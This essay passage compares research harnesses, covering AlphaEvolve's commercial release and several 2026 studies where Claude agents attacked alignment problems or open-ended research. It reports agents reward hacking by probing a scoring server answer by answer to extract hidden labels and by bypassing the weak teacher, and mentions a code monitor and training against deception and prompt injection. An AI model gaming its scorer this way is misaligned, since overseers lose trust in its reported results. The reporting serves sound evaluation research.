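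A 1% saving is worth millions of dollars to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but a university group with $30,000 of GPU time would save only $300, less than a modest search costs. Part of Google's advantage is that it runs the same code on an enormous scale, so small improvements are worth the effort of finding them.

The TPU circuit result was less valuable than it sounds, because the standard tools Google uses later in the design process also caught the unnecessary bits that AlphaEvolve found.

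Outsiders can apply the same method to their own systems. For example, a university could replay a year of jobs from its cluster in a simulator and evolve a scheduling rule with free software. The benefit would depend on how good the simulator is and how much wasted capacity there is to recover, and very little on who wrote the harness.

### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google now sells AlphaEvolve. It opened a private preview in December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced general availability on 9 July 2026. That was almost 14 months after the AlphaEvolve paper and more than nine months after outsiders could download ShinkaEvolve. People who wanted to use this method in late 2025 often had only the open versions.

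Customers provide a starting program and a scoring script. Google's service generates candidates, which customers run and score on their own computers before sending back the scores. Customers can therefore keep their scoring data private, but not the code being evolved. According to Google Cloud's *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*, each user needs a Gemini Enterprise licence, which can be of any tier or a trial. Google also charges for the candidates it generates. In its introductory tutorial, which includes a circle-packing example, this is the only charge because the scoring runs locally.

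Customers who must meet US government security standards such as FedRAMP have to request access to AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding assistant set up and run the search, but these work only with Python, and Google has tested them on only one section of code at a time. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using it for linear programs, such as the choice of radii once the centres are fixed, because existing algorithms solve them exactly.

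The customer results are encouraging, although Google selected them for an announcement. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4% over a version it had already optimised. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to its Frontier supercomputer to compile and test new GPU kernels on the machine's own chips. Like Google, all three had a system worth improving and a way to measure the improvement.

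Now that Google sells AlphaEvolve, a researcher could make a better comparison by running it and an open system on the same new problem, with the same scorer and budget and no published answer to aim at. If the open system could use the same Gemini models, any remaining gap would come mostly from the harness. Google's staff may still have a newer version than its customers, which this test wouldn't detect. The test also wouldn't cover research whose results no program can score, which Novikov and colleagues name as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

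## Research agents on alignment problems, inside Anthropic and outside

In 2026 Anthropic twice gave teams of agents a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A program could score the results both times, and the agents outscored the human researchers they were compared with. Outside researchers gave agents two open questions that a program could not score. Those agents handled the engineering well, but experts firmly rejected the papers they wrote. The tasks were so different that they probably explain most of the contrast. A better harness at Anthropic is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic released the code for both of its harnesses.

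### A weak model supervising a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the strong model doesn't see the correct ones during training. If it only imitates the weak model, it learns the mistakes too. Ideally, it learns the task despite the mistakes and becomes more accurate than the weak model.

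In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

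(achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

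The score doesn't show how large the gap was. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 80%, recovering 97% of the gap would raise accuracy by less than two points.

### Nine agents and a shared forum

Wen and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox. The harness gave them code for training and running models, working versions of earlier methods, and tools for submitting predictions, posting findings to a shared forum and exchanging code. It didn't prescribe any steps. The correct labels stayed on a remote server, which returned only a score.

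Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, so the agents weren't much cheaper. The agents got a far better result for the money, but they were also free to invent new methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. Some of the inventions were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples its teacher labeled most confidently, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It recovered 68% of the gap, and two people free to try new ideas might well have found it.

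The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some extracted correct labels from the server by submitting each possible answer to one question in turn, leaving every other prediction unchanged, and seeing which version scored higher. On other datasets, agents found ways to answer without using the weak teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the company detected and disqualified hacks of this kind.

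The experiment compared harness settings using the same model. In the run that reached 97%, each agent's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Nine agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times the human result, or less than 69%. These short suggestions therefore made a difference of about 28 points or more, although each figure comes from a single team of agents.

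Smaller tests during development also favoured a light harness. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a workflow of planning, coding and then training, the agents rushed into full training runs instead of first testing an idea on a small scale. Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better than having agents search a database, because the agents came across results they wouldn't have known to look for. Agents that could read the training logs looked more promising than an evolutionary search that selected ideas only by their scores, since an agent might find that a good idea had failed only because of a bad setting.

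### How well the methods carried over

When the researchers applied the agents' best method to the mathematics and coding datasets, retuning only its settings, it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that recovered 78% on the chat data. Anthropic has apparently never tested the method behind the 97% result at that scale.

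The failed method uses the student's preferences from before training to correct the teacher's labels, but on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues had asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two replies, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting its preferences might have worked. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The 97% is therefore a good measure of how well agents can raise a score, but not of how much useful research they did.

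Outsiders can repeat nearly all of this. Anthropic published the code, the datasets, the sandbox and the starting prompts. Anyone can download the two Qwen models, and Opus 4.6 was already publicly available. Only the Sonnet 4 test needed Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's staff had the advantage of a budget for failed harness designs, but outsiders can now use the results of that work for free.

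### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a more structured harness in August. The agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is reading).

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Each round began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier rounds, so the agent's context never filled up with old work. A separate monitor read the code before each run, and the evaluator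 scored only methods the monitor had approved. Among other things, the monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the new method's gain over the untrained model as a percentage of the gain needed for a perfect score. The April study used the same formula, but its ceiling was the score of a model trained on correct labels, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

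The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 60%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is

∛(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31

while the ordinary average would be 0.40. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. The need for several benchmarks became clear when one team optimised for a single test of prompt injection. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second test, and on a third it made the model worse.

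For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains ranged from 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks to 26% on the sycophancy ones. In simulated conversations, where one Claude model tries to provoke bad behaviour and then grades it, the trained models behaved better on almost every fault.

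However, all ten models became worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

### Researchers with one attempt each

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal for a training method. Chen and colleagues implemented the 30 proposals themselves and ran the training for each one three times.

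The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the people could not run their methods, while the agents could see each score and try again. An untested method can easily fail because of one bad setting, and the scoring penalized such failures heavily. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities.

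The agents also had far more attempts. Their result is the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It would have been fairer to compare the human ideas with each agent's first submission, or to give the people GPUs and two days to revise their methods.

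Another test compared thirty runs that began from a human proposal with thirty that began from the agents' own ideas, and the two groups did about equally well. For problems like these, a lack of expert suggestions at the start probably isn't what holds outsiders back. People still did important work before the agents started, choosing the faults and checking examples from each benchmark by hand.

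An experiment on the harness gave less certain results. On sycophancy, the full harness closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% when the agents couldn't see one another's findings. When the agents had no internet access, they closed 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without the survey. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs vary by more than these differences.

### What outsiders can repeat

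Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. Their main runs used Opus 4.8, which outsiders can pay to use, and target models that anyone can download. They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting GPUs, which a small research group could afford.

Two other experiments would be harder to repeat. In one, twelve agents worked on ten safety problems at once in a much larger open model. Only some of these problems, such as deception and sycophancy, were among the original ten faults. The obstacle for an outsider is the budget, since each agent had eight H100 GPUs for a week, a total of 16,128 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

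The other experiment required access to an unreleased model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

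This is more encouraging than the April attempt with Sonnet 4, partly because the agent worked directly on the large model and didn't have to transfer a method from a small one. But the audit covered only ten faults, and the agent had been trying to raise its score on that audit. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic doesn't sell unfinished versions of its models.

### Two research questions without a score

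In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program could score. They asked agents to answer the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

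One question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits as directions in its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from several developers. It had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for GPUs, a virtual machine with full web access, and eventually six days to work. It could start subagents and check its spending and remaining time. It could also request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

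The agents did the engineering with little help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The researchers stepped in three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

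The reviewers rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personality paper got a 2 (reject) and the paper on the alarm got a 1 (strong reject).

In the personality paper, the agent chose five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason. It measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list, which may have been circular because it had trained the models on text full of such words. The reviewer did find it interesting that training a model on a misaligned style of speech didn't make it give seriously misaligned answers.

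The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's alternative closely resembled published methods and was much less accurate on real data than on artificial data.

Both agents gave up on their best ideas early. The one studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed its search. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget, so a larger budget alone wouldn't have helped. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, and the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

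### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same budget and time limit. They also added an outer loop. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the loop then restarted the agent.

This agent, by contrast, spent its money too quickly. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It did find and use a dataset in which the data shift was real rather than artificial, which was a clear improvement. But the experiments were still too small, the paper made no new contribution, and the figures had formatting errors. This is Kirgis and colleagues' own assessment, and they don't give a score from the original authors.

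The rerun changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects, but it does make a fault specific to OpenClaw a less likely cause of the poor results. In both runs, the cause may have been that current models are bad at this kind of research, or that neither general-purpose harness had the features the research needs.

Kirgis and colleagues have reason to be cautious about their results. They studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some core team members were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team released the reviews and the agents' code and logs so that others could check their conclusions, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that wasn't yet public.

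They also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, at full strength, because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in advanced AI research. No public harness can close this gap between insiders and outsiders, because it comes from the model.

### Which differences could come from the harness

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Opus 4.8 but got very different results. The table compares the main conditions of all three studies.

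| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per problem | Nine in parallel | Five in parallel | One, with subagents |
| Time allowed | About five days | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Feedback | A score for each submission | A score for each approved method | Written reviews by AI |
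| Who chose the tests | The researchers | The researchers | The agent |
| Human standard | Two people tuning known methods for a week | Proposals written in up to eight hours, without testing | A conference paper that took months |

The last two rows are unrelated to the harness. Anthropic's agents never had to decide which data would convince an expert, because people had already made that decision when they built the benchmarks. The agents also had to beat a much lower human standard. Many of the people who lost to Chen and colleagues' agents could presumably have written a good conference paper given a few months.

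A better harness could plausibly have fixed some of the other problems. The early choice of a single approach is the clearest case, because Wen and colleagues' agents also settled on similar ideas until their prompts gave them different starting points. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule. A harness could run several agents on different ideas and prevent them all from writing until the 48 hours were up.

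The agents also forgot instructions as their runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given. A short program could check the page count, and starting each round in a fresh session, as Chen and colleagues did, might have prevented some of the forgetting. The OpenClaw bug made the forgetting worse because every crash forced a restart that lost part of the agent's context. The agent working on the alarm question restarted 14 times, and the one working on the personality question restarted five times. The paper with more crashes scored lower, but two papers are weak evidence of a link, and both had the same kinds of faults.

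It is much less clear whether a harness could have supplied the judgment the agents lacked. The agents already had the reviews, the money and the ability to start again with a clean context. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 revise the harness after their pilot runs, but the model overcorrected for single examples and didn't fix the main problems. OpenClaw can also support at least some long projects, since an earlier agent using it with Opus 4.6 had built and published an iPhone app on its own.

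A fixed score supplies some of that judgment, because an agent with a weak idea sees a low number and can try something else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research lack such a check, so both agents and people may miss errors in them. If that's right, rapid progress on the ten known faults is weak evidence of how well agents would do on those parts.

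### A swap experiment

A direct test would swap the harnesses while keeping the model and the questions the same. One group of runs would use Chen and colleagues' released harness, and the other OpenClaw with the bug fixed. Both would run the same version of Opus 4.8 with $3,000 for model use, equal GPU time, six days, the same web access and the same AI reviewers. The five parallel agents in Chen and colleagues' harness would share that budget. Nobody could intervene during a run.

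Each question would also come in two forms. In the first, the agent writes a paper, and experts grade it without knowing which harness produced it. In the second, the agent tries to raise a score. The alarm question would suit the second form well. Researchers could collect datasets in which some changes reduce a model's accuracy and others are harmless, give the agent scores on some of the datasets, and use the rest for the final test.

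Chen and colleagues' harness ranks methods by score, so it would need a small change for the first form. The AI reviewers' ratings could replace the benchmark scores, as long as the agents in OpenClaw received the same ratings.

If Chen and colleagues' harness did better on both forms, it would probably be the better research harness in general. If it did better only when there was a score, its advantage would be in optimisation. If both harnesses produced good alarms but poor papers, the lack of a score would be the main reason for the failures Kirgis and colleagues saw. A poor result on both forms would suggest the model can't yet answer the question, at least with that budget.

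The experiment would need more than two questions. If repeated runs on the same question differ by a standard deviation of *σ* points and the true difference between the harnesses is *δ* points, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

questions, each run once in each harness. With *σ* = 1, a guess, it would take about 16 questions to detect a one-point difference on the six-point scale. The papers alone would cost 16 × 2 × $3,000 = $96,000 for model use, plus GPUs and the experts' time. A two-point difference, enough to turn a reject into a borderline accept, would take only about four questions and $24,000, or slightly more because the formula is too optimistic for such small samples.

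The experts would also have to check the data and code. A harness that is good at satisfying reviewers might produce more persuasive papers that are no more correct, and a reviewer who reads only the text could miss this.

Outsiders could run all of this with public tools, but they would be testing only the harness Anthropic published for this project. Anthropic's researchers may use a different harness in their daily work. The company could add that harness as a third group and keep its design secret by sending the reviewers only the finished papers.
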